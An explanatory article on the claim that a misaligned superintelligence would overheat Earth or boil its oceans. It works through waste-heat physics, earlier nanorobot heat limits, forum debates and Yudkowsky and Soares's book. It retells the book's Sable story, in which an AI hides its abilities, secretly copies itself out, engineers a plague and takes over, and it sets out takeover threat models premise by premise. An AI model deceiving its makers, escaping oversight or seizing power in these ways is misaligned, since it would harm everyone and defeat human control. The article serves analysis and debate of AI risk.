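# The claim that a misaligned AI would boil the oceans, and its critics

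## What the scenario says and the physics it uses

The claim that a misaligned AI would boil the oceans comes from the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. The scenario concerns one powerful enough to act against human wishes, usually a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every mental task. This AI is indifferent to people and has a goal that more energy, machines and computers would serve, so it builds factories and power plants that build more of both, and runs them on nuclear fusion. Eventually this industry gives off more heat than Earth can shed at any temperature people could survive, and everyone dies as a by-product. In the most extreme versions, the oceans turn to steam. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought a version of this scenario to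 a wide readership in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Critics dispute nearly every step of the scenario that concerns what an AI would want or be able to do. The physics is much less contentious, and most of it can be worked out with a pocket calculator.

### Why energy use ends as heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A power plant loses part of its fuel's energy as heat on the spot. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put that loss at half or more across today's economy. The rest leaves the plant as electricity, which also turns into heat once it is used. Friction warms a motor's bearings, walls absorb a lamp's light, and a computer chip turns practically all the power it draws into heat. Some energy escapes, for instance as light that shines out into space, but so little that Balbi and Lingam treat waste heat as equal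 to energy use.

Computers also turn the energy they use into heat. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, an essay on AI's heat output, Zhu and Zhu (2026) cite Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release for each bit it erases. Real hardware releases orders of magnitude more than this minimum, so chips could become much more efficient. But a more efficient chip only does more computing with each joule, which still ends up as heat. An AI that used every efficiency gain to do more computing would therefore heat the planet just as much as before.

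But the source of the energy matters a great deal. Sunlight that falls on a desert warms the desert whether or not somebody puts a solar panel there. Fusion releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so it adds to what the Sun already delivers. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a study of how long energy demand could keep growing exponentially, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) call this "new" heat and put fossil fuels in the same class.

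Solar power also adds some heat, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb light that Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black panel on ground of average brightness adds heat equal to about 30% of the power it collects. By their formula, covering the whole globe with black panels would warm the surface by about 27 °C. If mirrors or satellites redirect sunlight to Earth from space, all of that energy is new heat.

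The scenario includes fusion because its fuel is so plentiful that heat, rather than fuel supply, would limit how much energy an industry could use. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium at about 644,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), which is roughly a thousand years of present consumption. An industry a thousand times larger would use it up in one year. They estimate that deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in seawater, could supply 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough to run the same enlarged industry for 25 million years. The physicist Tom Murphy similarly estimated in *Nuclear Fusion*, a post on his blog Do the Math, that the oceans could meet present demand for billions of years.

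### The energy balance

Earth sits in a vacuum and can lose heat in only one way that matters, by radiating infrared light into space. A warmer body radiates more. If a planet takes in or produces more energy than it radiates, it warms until the two match, and the temperature at which they match is its equilibrium temperature:

T = (j/σ)^(1/4)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, a scale with degrees the same size as Celsius but starting at absolute zero, so 0 °C is 273 K. The power in watts that each square metre of surface has to shed is j, which is absorbed sunlight plus waste heat. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Because temperature rises with the fourth root of j, a planet that has to shed 16% more heat needs to become only about 4% hotter. That 4% is measured from absolute zero, so for Earth it is roughly ten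 degrees.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, 1,361 watts reach every square metre that faces the Sun directly. Earth intercepts this light as a disc but radiates heat from its whole surface, which has four times the area, so the average over the surface is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of that, and Earth absorbs the other 238 watts. Some forum posts give the absorbed amount as 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is the amount intercepted before reflection. This error overstates absorbed sunlight by more than 40% and makes any given amount of waste heat look less serious than it is.

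With j at 238, the formula gives 255 K (−18 °C). The actual average surface temperature is about 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases trap some of the outgoing infrared. Balbi and Lingam account for this with a factor for how easily infrared escapes through the atmosphere. The factor cancels when they calculate the percentage by which waste heat raises the temperature, so the simple formula gives the right percentage as long as the atmosphere stays the same.

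World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), and Nachtrieb and Smith use 633 exajoules as their starting figure. Those figures correspond to a continuous 19 to 20 terawatts (trillion watts). Spread over Earth's 510 trillion square metres, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which raises the equilibrium temperature by around a hundredth of a degree. Outside dense cities, waste heat has very little effect on temperature today. Greenhouse gases from human activity currently trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, according to the figure Balbi and Lingam cite, which is nearly seventy times as much as waste heat adds.

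At a thousand times present use, the waste heat is close to 40 watts per square metre and j rises to about 277. The formula then gives 264 to 265 K, a warming of about 10 K. (Starting from the real surface temperature of 288 K, the same proportional rise is about 11 K.)

That is only the direct effect. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, so the actual warming would be larger. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which evaporation and heating reinforce each other, would begin well before the oceans reached 100 °C.

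### Lethal warming and literal boiling

People who argue about this scenario often conflate lethal warming, which would make Earth's surface unlivable for unprotected people, with literal boiling, which would turn the oceans to steam. Nachtrieb and Smith do this when they define a "Kelvin Limit" at a surface temperature of 373 K (100 °C) and describe it as the point where the planet becomes uninhabitable. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, objects that people would be in trouble long before the surface got that hot.

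Balbi and Lingam supply some intermediate marks from the research on climate and habitability. A rapid rise of about 6 K might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At about 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for placental mammals, humans included. Near 330 K, give or take ten, comes the "moist greenhouse", a state in which a planet can lose much of its liquid water. Their formula also gives the waste heat needed to reach each mark, on the assumption that nothing else about the climate changes:

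| Average surface temperature | Warming | Consequence | Waste heat relative to absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 K (21 °C) | 6 K | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9% | about 500 |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 12 K | Large regions too hot for humans and other placental mammals | 18% | about 1,100 |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 42 K | Moist greenhouse | 72% | about 4,500 |
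| 373 K (100 °C) | 85 K | Boiling point of water at sea level | 180% | about 11,000 |

Warming becomes lethal everywhere somewhere between the second and third rows. A planet 12 K warmer would still have cold regions where people could live outdoors, at least while they could find food, but a planet averaging 57 °C would have no such regions.

The last row is the least certain. Nachtrieb and Smith put boiling at about 22,000 times present use, twice the number in the table. Their result implies a starting temperature of about 255 K, the value for an Earth without a greenhouse effect, so it overstates the warming needed to reach boiling. Water vapour feedback would lower all the multiples in the table, probably by a good deal in the lower rows. Even at an equilibrium temperature of 373 K, the oceans would still have to absorb an enormous amount of heat before they turned to steam.

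Warming could kill everyone without boiling the oceans, so a critic who rules out boiling has not shown that people would survive. Defenders still need more than lethal warming to support the claim that the oceans would boil. Reaching the boiling point takes about ten times as much power as 12 K of warming, but an industry that keeps doubling in size would grow tenfold in a little over three doublings.

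Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space as ways for a civilisation to offset its waste heat. At its present temperature Earth sheds 238 watts per square metre, so even if a shade blocked all sunlight and left the planet in permanent darkness, industry could release only that much heat without warming it. This is about 6,000 times present energy use.

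### The heat limit before the AI debate

This arithmetic predates its use in arguments about AI. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, wrote in 1969 that all the energy people use turns into heat, and that at the growth rates of the time this heat would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in under two hundred years. That would require energy use to grow by about 5% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith put the actual average since 1964 at 2.1%, which is much of the reason later authors arrive at longer times.

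The best-known of the later calculations is Murphy's. In *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a 2011 post on the blog Do the Math, he took the historical growth rate of US energy use, 2.9% a year, and lowered it to 2.3% because that rate conveniently multiplies consumption by ten every century. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, he included the growing heat output in the energy balance and added a flat 33 K for the greenhouse effect. Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight after roughly 400 years, and the surface reaches the boiling point of water soon afterwards. Energy use passes a thousand times its present level after 300 years, when the first large regions become uninhabitable, about a century before the surface reaches boiling point.

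Balbi and Lingam, approaching the problem from astrobiology, asked how long any technological species could keep growing on an Earth-like planet before it ruined the planet, and whether this might help explain why nobody has detected one. Their answer is under about 1,000 years if energy use grows by around 1% a year or more. They count from the start of exponential growth, which they put at about 1800 for humanity, so two centuries have already passed. Large changes in the assumed power have a modest effect on the result, because the time depends only on the logarithm of that power. At 2.3% growth, cutting the waste heat from every process by nine tenths would postpone the limit by one century.

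Murphy meant his figure to show that extrapolating growth is absurd, not to forecast what would happen. He expected energy use to level off or fall long before waste heat became a problem, since population growth will slow and the fossil fuels behind the past two centuries of expansion will run down. These reasons apply to human demand, but much less to fusion-powered industry that machines build and run for their own purposes. The writers who warn of boiling oceans also generally have in mind growth far faster than 2.3% a year.

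## Who has made the claim, and in what words

### Heat as a brake on runaway nanorobots

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) studies how quickly microscopic robots could eat the living world. The robots would take plants and animals apart for their carbon and energy and build copies of themselves. Eric Drexler had warned of this danger in *Engines of Creation*, and nanotechnologists call it the "gray goo problem". Freitas names artificial intelligence at the outset as another possible danger, but his subject is nanotechnology. The later claim about AI shares his method of calculating how much heat an exponentially growing population of machines would give off and how hot Earth would get as a result.

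Freitas supposed that the simplest workable robot would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. Without a heat limit, the descendants of a single robot could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would take weeks to carry them around the globe from one starting point, but someone could avoid that delay by releasing robots in many places at once.

Heat is harder to get round. Freitas concentrated on the last doubling, in which robots that have already eaten half the biosphere eat the other half. With the designs he thought likely, building a kilogram of robot would release about 100 million joules, so the last doubling would release around 5 × 10^23 joules in all. If the robots take their time, Earth radiates this heat away and warms only a little. Keeping the warming to about 4 °C would stretch the last doubling to some 20 months, whereas robots that let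 the surface reach the boiling point of water could finish it in about two weeks. (Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process. By his own reckoning, though, heat would already slow the doublings before the last one, and the entire slowed stage would take twice as long, or more than three years.)

His rough energy balance assumes that Earth absorbs all the sunlight it intercepts, and it leaves out the greenhouse effect. These errors partly cancel, giving a starting temperature of 281 K, not far from the real 288 K.

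Freitas drew the reassuring conclusion that heat would both limit the robots and reveal them. Fast robots would run hot, and above 100 °C they would boil the plants and animals they feed on, losing the wet chemistry they might depend on. Slow robots would still warm the planet enough for climatologists to notice, giving the authorities time to deploy defences. In his account, the robots would kill by eating living things rather than by heating them.

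Peter McCluskey replied that the robots could do their damage without producing much heat. A robot might turn a tenth of the local biomass into copies of itself and keep the rest in a "stomach" for later. Destruction could then spread ten times faster than the heat calculation suggests, because shredding living things kills them even if the robot doesn't digest them.

Freitas had come closer to the AI scenario a year earlier. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) is about machines people would want to have, and one section estimates how much power they could use worldwide before their heat upset the climate. Freitas put the limit at about 10^15 watts, roughly fifty times present energy use. At the power density he expected of working nanorobots, that allows 10^11 kilograms of them, or about 10 kilograms per person for ten billion people. He added that climatologists had speculated that twice this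 power might melt the polar ice caps. Spread over the globe, 2 × 10^15 watts is 3.9 watts per square metre, which by the simple energy balance would directly warm the surface by a little over 1 °C.

He also considered ways around the limit. He rejected giant sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis, and concluded that people could ultimately escape the limit only by taking their technology into space. This reasoning assumes that whoever faces the limit wants to keep plants alive.

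### From nanorobots to indifferent AI

An AI that did not care about plants or people would have no reason to stop at 10^15 watts. Writers on AI-safety forums have mentioned waste heat only as one example in a list of side effects, without any calculation. An AI might build self-copying machines, dump the heat from "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), or remove oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts metal and feeds fires. People would then die much as a rare plant dies out when builders clear its habitat without thinking about it. The forum writers concluded that someone supervising such an AI by reading its thoughts would find no plan to kill anyone, because there would be none. Some readers objected that an AI could hardly gain so much power without thinking about how to get past its overseers.

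In the post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gave three reasons why an AI with no feelings about humanity either way would still wipe it out. He did not mention industrial heat. The AI could burn the biosphere for energy, since by his recollection a square metre of it yields ten times as much as a day of sunlight on the same area. (Freitas's figures for land give the same ratio.) It could enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, and Earth would freeze. And it might want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence.

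The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that Soares had picked the wrong mechanism. He wrote in a comment under the post that "byproducts of rapid industrialization trash Earth's climate" was a far more important consideration than the Dyson sphere, and more intuitively plausible. He stated flatly that an AI society developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people along the way. He did not say which byproducts he meant, but waste heat, greenhouse gases and poisons all fit the description.

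Christiano did not think this was the most likely way for people to die, either. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and he guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI very little. Of the four causes he listed, he put indifference combined with a desire for resources last, below wars between AI systems, killings by weaker AIs during the takeover, and AIs whose preferences conflict with people's survival. Fast industrial growth plays a part in wars between AIs, because an AI might gain a lot from being a few days ahead of its rival.

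The phrase about boiling the oceans eventually became common enough that a forum reader asked what model lay behind it and whether anyone had published one. The replies use world energy figures for 2023. One commenter knew of no citation but recalled the gist, that fusing hydrogen on Earth could release enough heat to boil the oceans, or at least to make the planet uninhabitable for people living as they do now. The same commenter expected that this would not happen, mainly because it would save an AI so little time. Another worked through the energy balance for a thousandfold increase in energy use.

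In a further reply, a commenter put the power density of nanotechnology at 10 kilowatts per kilogram and said that 16 kilograms of it per person, for ten billion people, would melt the polar ice caps. The power density comes from Freitas's *Nanomedicine*, and the total of 1.6 × 10^15 watts is close to the figure he had passed on from climatologists. The commenter added that literal boiling would take a couple more orders of magnitude, which agrees with the energy balance figure of about 2 × 10^17 watts. The phrase therefore had a quantitative basis, but Freitas had presented it as a limit on medical and industrial nanorobots under human control.

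### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole.

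The book describes the heating of Earth in a fictional story about an AI named Sable. The technical writer Tom Johnson retells it in a review that he marks as partly AI-assisted, *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026). Sable hides its abilities from its makers and secretly copies itself to outside computers. After an engineered plague has made people dependent on it, it develops molecular machines and fusion reactors. The fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for people but still cool enough for factories. The oceans, used as coolant, boil away, and eventually all of Earth's matter goes into factories, solar panels and computers. Johnson also quotes the phrase "enough to boil the oceans" from the book.

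In this story, the temperature stops rising at a point that suits the factories. How hot that is depends on what the factories are made of. Freitas noted that diamond burns in air at somewhere between 870 and 1,070 K, and that sapphire, which does not burn, softens only at about 2,070 K. A planet at 1,000 K could shed about fifty times as much heat as one at the boiling point of water, so an AI with heat-resistant machinery could run a far larger industry on Earth if it let the surface get that hot. But the machines would also work less well. Freitas cites an estimate that a tiny force sensor with a 0.2% chance of a false reading at 300 K would have a 3% chance at 500 K and a 16% chance at 1,000 K. The best temperature for the factories might therefore be well below the highest they could survive, though still far above what people could survive.

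Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that everyone dies, and they offer the overheating in their story as one example of how that could happen, not as a prediction of events. By Johnson's account, they compare their forecast to saying that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which anybody can foresee without tracing the path of each molecule. They also say that people today can no more picture a superintelligence's weapons than an Aztec warrior could have understood a Spanish gun. Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on whether industry would ever heat Earth very much.

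Reviewers complained about this combination of a conclusion stated as certain and fictional details. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Johnson quotes, called the book's fiction and parables a distraction and a poor substitute for arguments. Nina Panickssery, who reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong, objected that the book blurs the line between what could happen in theory and what will happen in practice. Her complaint applies well to the heating passage. The physics shows that a large enough fusion industry would make Earth unlivable, but not that an AI would be likely to build one here. Johnson thought the story had crossed into science fiction by this point, and suggested that a danger so hard to picture would never frighten people the way a mushroom cloud does.

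Yudkowsky and Soares also make the claim in their own voice, outside the story, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the book's online supplement. There they answer the objection that Earth is too small to be worth destroying, given that it catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. They give several reasons to expect that an AI would not spare Earth. One is that the AI will start out on Earth, with its "vast oceans waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant for computation". Others are that Earth's matter could go into probes to other stars and that leaving the planet alone would delay the AI. They do not support the claim about the oceans with figures for the size of the industry, the heat it would release or the time it would need. Their case does not rest entirely on that claim, because they also consider an AI that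 gets into space easily without destroying Earth on the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would probably still take the Sun's light, and that the usual plans for capturing it would not leave enough for Earth's plants and climate. Most of these plans involve a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. In an endnote to the same page of the supplement, they add that the infrared from the collectors "would cook Earth if it weren't carefully aimed". Leaving a gap for sunlight would take effort too, because collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would not stay in line with the planet unless the AI arranged for it to. They concede that the AI could probably preserve Earth, but their point is that it would have to choose to make the effort.

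Yudkowsky gave the shortest version in an interview on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast. The news summary *Forget woke chatbots* reports him saying that something very powerful and indifferent tends to wipe people out, either on purpose or as a side effect. His example of a side effect was that Earth can radiate only so much heat, so if an AI's fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". In other scenarios he described, the AI kills people deliberately so that they cannot build it a rival. The quoted remark is about how much heat people can bear and does not require the oceans to boil.

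The claim easily changes as others repeat it. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Yudkowsky warned of nuclear power plants and data centres, but didn't mention fusion. If these were ordinary fission plants, they would soon run short of uranium. Johnson's January 2026 summary puts people overheating and oceans boiling off as coolant in a single sentence, as if one came with the other. Other writing from 2026 connects AI and waste heat without making the claim. Nachtrieb and Smith's arithmetic, for instance, doesn't depend on whether any AI is misaligned.

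### Four claims under one phrase

People who talk about an AI boiling the oceans may have any of four things in mind.

| Claim | Who makes it | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Industry makes Earth lethally hot as a side effect | Yudkowsky on *Hard Fork* | Conditional warning |
| | Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* | Conditional forecast of climate damage, with the cause left open |
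| | Yudkowsky and Soares, in the Sable story | Fiction used as illustration |
| The AI deliberately uses the oceans as coolant | Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement | Example in an argument |
| | The Sable story, as Johnson retells it | Fiction used as illustration |
| The oceans literally boil | Yudkowsky and Soares, in the book and the supplement | Illustration, with no calculation |
| Infrared from a Dyson swarm cooks Earth | Yudkowsky and Soares, in an endnote to the supplement | Conditional aside |

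Lethal warming would require the smallest industry and the least specific goals on the AI's part. It could happen even if the AI had no use for the oceans and didn't notice them.

The oceans are a natural choice of coolant for an engineer, because evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.3 million joules. Power stations have cooling towers for the same reason. But the vapour carries the heat only as far as the atmosphere, where it condenses, releases the heat and falls as rain. The heat still has to leave Earth as infrared. An AI could therefore cool its computers with seawater indefinitely without using up the sea. The oceans would boil off for good only if the whole planet became too hot for the vapour to rain out. The coolant version of the claim adds a motive for heating the water, but the limits set by Earth's energy balance still apply.

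Heating all the seawater on Earth to 100 °C and turning it to steam would take roughly 3.6 × 10^27 joules, ignoring the rise in boiling point as steam builds up in the atmosphere. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, which would warm the oceans and land by a hundredth of a degree. Machines powered by biomass could therefore never boil the sea. Fusion could provide enough energy, because the deuterium in seawater holds more than four thousand times the amount needed, on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures. None of the statements above includes an argument that an AI would literally boil the oceans.

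The Dyson swarm belongs to a later stage, when most industry is already in space, and its heat comes from sunlight instead of fusion on Earth. Whether it would overheat Earth depends on where the collectors are. If they all orbited closer to the Sun than Earth does, caught all the sunlight, and radiated it evenly outwards as infrared, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now. But it would absorb nearly all of that power, including the share it now reflects, and by the simple energy balance this could warm the surface by up to 27 K. The true figure would probably be lower, because greenhouse gases would absorb much of the infrared high in the atmosphere before it reached the ground. If a complete swarm were just outside Earth's orbit, its collectors would run at around 120 °C, and Earth, enclosed by them, would get at least that hot. If the AI instead pointed the waste heat away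 from Earth, the planet would freeze, as in Soares's 2023 post.

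## The argument, premise by premise

The statements quoted so far leave most of the reasoning unstated. In full, the argument has six premises:

1. A misaligned AI holds effective power, so people cannot stop what it builds.
2. More energy and computing would serve its goals, and it wants them soon.
3. Industry on Earth can keep growing until the planet's ability to shed heat limits it, because fuel and materials do not run short first.
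4. Machines go on working at temperatures that kill people.
5. Moving industry elsewhere first, or getting rid of the heat some other way, would cost the AI more than it is willing to pay.
6. Nothing else gives the AI a reason to protect people.

If all six are true, lethal warming follows. The AI expands because it wants to and can, its machines survive the heat, and nobody both able and willing to stop them does so before Earth's surface becomes unlivable. Literal boiling does not follow, because an AI could fit all six premises and still leave Earth, or stop growing, with the oceans largely intact. Boiling takes a seventh premise:

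7. The AI keeps enough industry running on Earth, for long enough, to turn the oceans to steam.

Premise 1 matters more to the argument than it may seem to. A commenter on an AI-safety forum argued that hardware massive enough to overheat the planet would take time to build and would cause smaller problems on the way, so ordinary environmental rules could stop it unless the builders also controlled the military. Premise 1 assumes the AI has that control, but leaves open whether anyone would still be alive to be harmed by the heat after the AI seized power.

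Yudkowsky and Soares defend premises 2, 5 and 6 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI would hurry because distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. They also argue that 8 billion humans at 100 watts each need only 800 gigawatts, but that an AI would spare even that only if it valued the result above everything else it could do with the power. Protecting people would require the AI to give up more than 800 gigawatts. To keep warming below 12 K, it would have to limit industry on Earth to about 2 × 10^16 watts and forgo whatever it could have run there beyond that. This makes premise 6 more important, because a weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough for the AI to give up 800 gigawatts but not the larger amount. That amount depends on premise 5, which critics attack by arguing that industry would soon move into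 space and that staying on Earth would save the AI little time.

Premises 3 and 4 are about physics and engineering, so numbers can test them.

### Fuel

Seawater contains about 4.6 × 10^16 kg of deuterium. Fusing all of it into helium would release about 1.6 × 10^31 joules, as much as the Sun gives off in half a day. Heating and vaporising the oceans would take roughly 4 × 10^27 joules, about four thousand times less, so the deuterium in one kilogram of seawater, about 33 milligrams, could boil away four thousand kilograms. A reactor that fused deuterium nuclei in pairs and discarded the resulting tritium and helium-3 would release only about a quarter of the energy, which is still about a thousand times the amount needed to boil the oceans.

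No power station runs on fusion yet, and pure deuterium is harder to fuse than the deuterium–tritium mixture that most projects plan to use. Premise 3 therefore requires the AI to solve an engineering problem that people have not solved.

Fission is a poor substitute for fusion. On a rough estimate, the uranium and thorium in the continental crust hold about as much energy as the deuterium in the sea. But they make up only parts per million of ordinary rock, so the AI would have to crush much of the crust to collect them. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily. The rest, and all the thorium, must first absorb neutrons in a breeder reactor. The coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith count as remaining would supply one six-thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. Releasing all that energy into the water at once would warm the oceans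 by about 0.1 K.

Heat rising from Earth's interior would not supply enough energy either. Freitas puts it at 0.05 watts per square metre, barely more than people already use. The only other large source on Earth is sunlight, and covering the globe in black panels to collect it would cause lethal warming but would not come close to boiling the oceans.

### Machinery

The figure of 10 kilowatts per kilogram for molecular machines rests on Freitas's assumption that working nanorobots typically give off ten million watts per cubic metre. At that power density, the industry that warms Earth by 12 K would weigh about 2 billion tonnes, roughly as much as the steel the world makes in a year. There would be enough raw material, since many of the designs consist largely of carbon and, by Freitas's figures, the carbon in the atmosphere alone weighs more than two hundred times as much as these machines.

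The 10 kilowatts is a design estimate, since nobody has built machines of this kind. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group hoping to build a factory that assembles products atom by atom, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to such a factory dates from 2025. Freitas's later paper on runaway nanorobots gives a range of 10^5 to 10^9 watts per cubic metre for the designs of the time. With that range, the 2 billion tonnes could be anywhere from 20 million to 200 billion.

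The low end of the range is about 100 watts per kilogram, which is close to what a rack of AI servers gives off today. So premise 3 does not depend on molecular machines. An AI without them would have to build roughly a hundred times as much hardware, plus the power plants to run it, and would take longer to reach the limit.

Eric Drexler calculated in his book *Nanosystems* that molecular motors could handle more than 10^15 watts per cubic metre. The Foresight Institute's *More energy* calculates that, at this density, motors handling as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth would fit in a small apartment. But Drexler added that a cubic metre of these motors presumably could not run steadily, because nothing could cool it. For machines this compact, cooling limits how much power they can handle at every scale, from a single motor to the planet.

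### How much heat the oceans can take

By the simple energy balance, industry would have to give off 1.8 times as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun to bring the surface to 100 °C. Water vapour makes the required amount much smaller, for reasons Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. A warming ocean puts more vapour into the air until only the upper layers of the atmosphere radiate to space. The temperature of those layers depends on how water condenses and hardly at all on the surface temperature. Further heating therefore adds vapour at the bottom of the atmosphere without increasing the heat radiated to space.

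Goldblatt and Watson estimate that such an atmosphere can radiate at most about 300 watts per square metre. Earth now radiates about 240, so an extra 60, kept up indefinitely, would evaporate the oceans completely. Over Earth's whole surface, that is about 3 × 10^16 watts, or 1,500 times present energy use. It is only about 40% more than the simple formula gives for 12 K of warming.

Goldblatt and Watson mainly asked whether carbon dioxide could set off this runaway, and they thought it very unlikely. Carbon dioxide warms the surface without changing how much heat Earth has to shed, whereas waste heat increases that amount, as a brighter Sun would.

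The closest natural counterpart is a planet heated from within by tides. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, examined rocky planets on elongated orbits, where the star's gravity flexes the planet. The flexing heats the rock, and this heat reaches the surface in addition to the starlight. They take 295 watts per square metre as the runaway threshold and calculate that tidal heat alone may exceed it on two planets, TOI-6716 b and TOI-912 b. Astronomers have not yet confirmed that the two orbits are elongated enough.

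Earth's threshold of 1,500 times present energy use is approximate, and more likely too low than too high. The calculations assume air saturated with water, but in the real tropics, columns of drier air let heat escape. Clouds could move the threshold either way, and Goldblatt and Watson admit that nobody understands them well in such a hot atmosphere.

Even past the threshold, the oceans would evaporate without boiling the way a kettle does. With the surface at 100 °C, the air would hold enough water vapour to add about one atmosphere of pressure, which is well under 1% of the ocean's water. The weight of that vapour would raise the boiling point, so the rest would stay liquid. Some liquid would remain until 647 K (374 °C), above which water and steam are no longer distinct. Using a three-dimensional climate model, *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023)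 found a long phase of evaporation and thickening cloud, followed by rapid heating once the ocean was gone.

Estimates of the energy needed to boil the oceans differ mainly in what they include, and most come from studies of giant asteroid impacts on the young Earth. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (2022) uses 5 × 10^27 joules to vaporise one ocean and calculates that an asteroid about 710 km across could deliver that much. Zahnle, Lupu and colleagues (2020), in *Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth*, get 8 × 10^27 joules because they also include the energy to heat the steam by 1,500 K. The bare minimum is 4 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun gives off in about ten seconds.

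### The oceans as a one-time heat sink

The oceans are useful as a coolant because warming and vaporising them absorbs 4 × 10^27 joules. Warming them to 100 °C takes about an eighth of that energy, and vaporising them takes the rest. As long as liquid water remains, industry can give off far more heat than Earth radiates, because the surplus goes into warming and evaporating the water. Machines cooled by seawater can also stay close to its temperature.

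The further industry's energy use exceeds the runaway threshold, the faster the oceans boil away. At 2,000 times present energy use, only a little above the threshold, the oceans would take well over ten thousand years to turn to steam. At ten times the sunlight Earth absorbs, they would take about a century, and at a thousand times, about a year. Premise 7 is therefore partly a claim about time, because an AI could cross the threshold, stay on Earth for decades and still leave most of the ocean liquid.

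The AI could use this heat sink only once. Once all the water has turned to steam, the surplus heat can only make the steam, rock and machines hotter. *Beyond runaway* (2021) describes how a planet in this state keeps getting hotter after its oceans have gone, as long as the heat it radiates does not rise with its surface temperature.

If an AI boiled the oceans and then switched everything off, Earth would stay hot for thousands of years because the stored heat would escape slowly. In the impact calculations by Zahnle and colleagues, a steam atmosphere loses a net 150 watts per square metre, so it takes on the order of a thousand years to cool from 1,400 K to 800 K.

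To use the oceans' full capacity to absorb heat, an AI would also have to pump up deep water or put its machines down there. Zahnle and colleagues found that when an impact leaves part of the ocean liquid, hot steam lies on top of the cooler water and does not mix with it. In their example, the heat passing down into the ocean is only about 30% of what the planet loses to space. Factories on land would likewise heat the air much faster than the deep sea.

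### When the machines overheat

Premise 4 is easy to accept at the temperatures that kill people. On a planet averaging 57 °C, nobody could live outdoors anywhere, but ordinary computer chips run at 80 or 90 °C and could still lose heat to the air. The premise is harder to accept if industry keeps growing, because the heat that is supposedly its only limit eventually affects the machines too.

The table shows how hot Earth would get if it had no atmosphere and radiated straight from the ground. Freitas took about 2,000 K as the highest temperature his machines could reasonably withstand, although a few materials, such as titanium carbide, don't melt until around 3,400 K. The last two columns assume that power plants run their hot side at 2,000 K.

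| Waste heat relative to absorbed sunlight | Waste heat (watts) | Temperature | Maximum efficiency | Useful power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 × 10^18 | 460 K | 77% | 9 × 10^17 |
| 100 times | 1.2 × 10^19 | 810 K | 60% | 7 × 10^18 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1,430 K | 28% | 3.4 × 10^19 |
| 3,800 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 2,000 K | 0% | 0 |

Efficiency falls because a heat engine works on the difference between a hot side and a cold side. The formula, which Balbi and Lingam quote, is

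η = 1 − T_C/T_H

where η is the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work, T_H is the temperature of its hot side and T_C that of its surroundings. As the planet approaches 2,000 K, the difference disappears and the engine stops.

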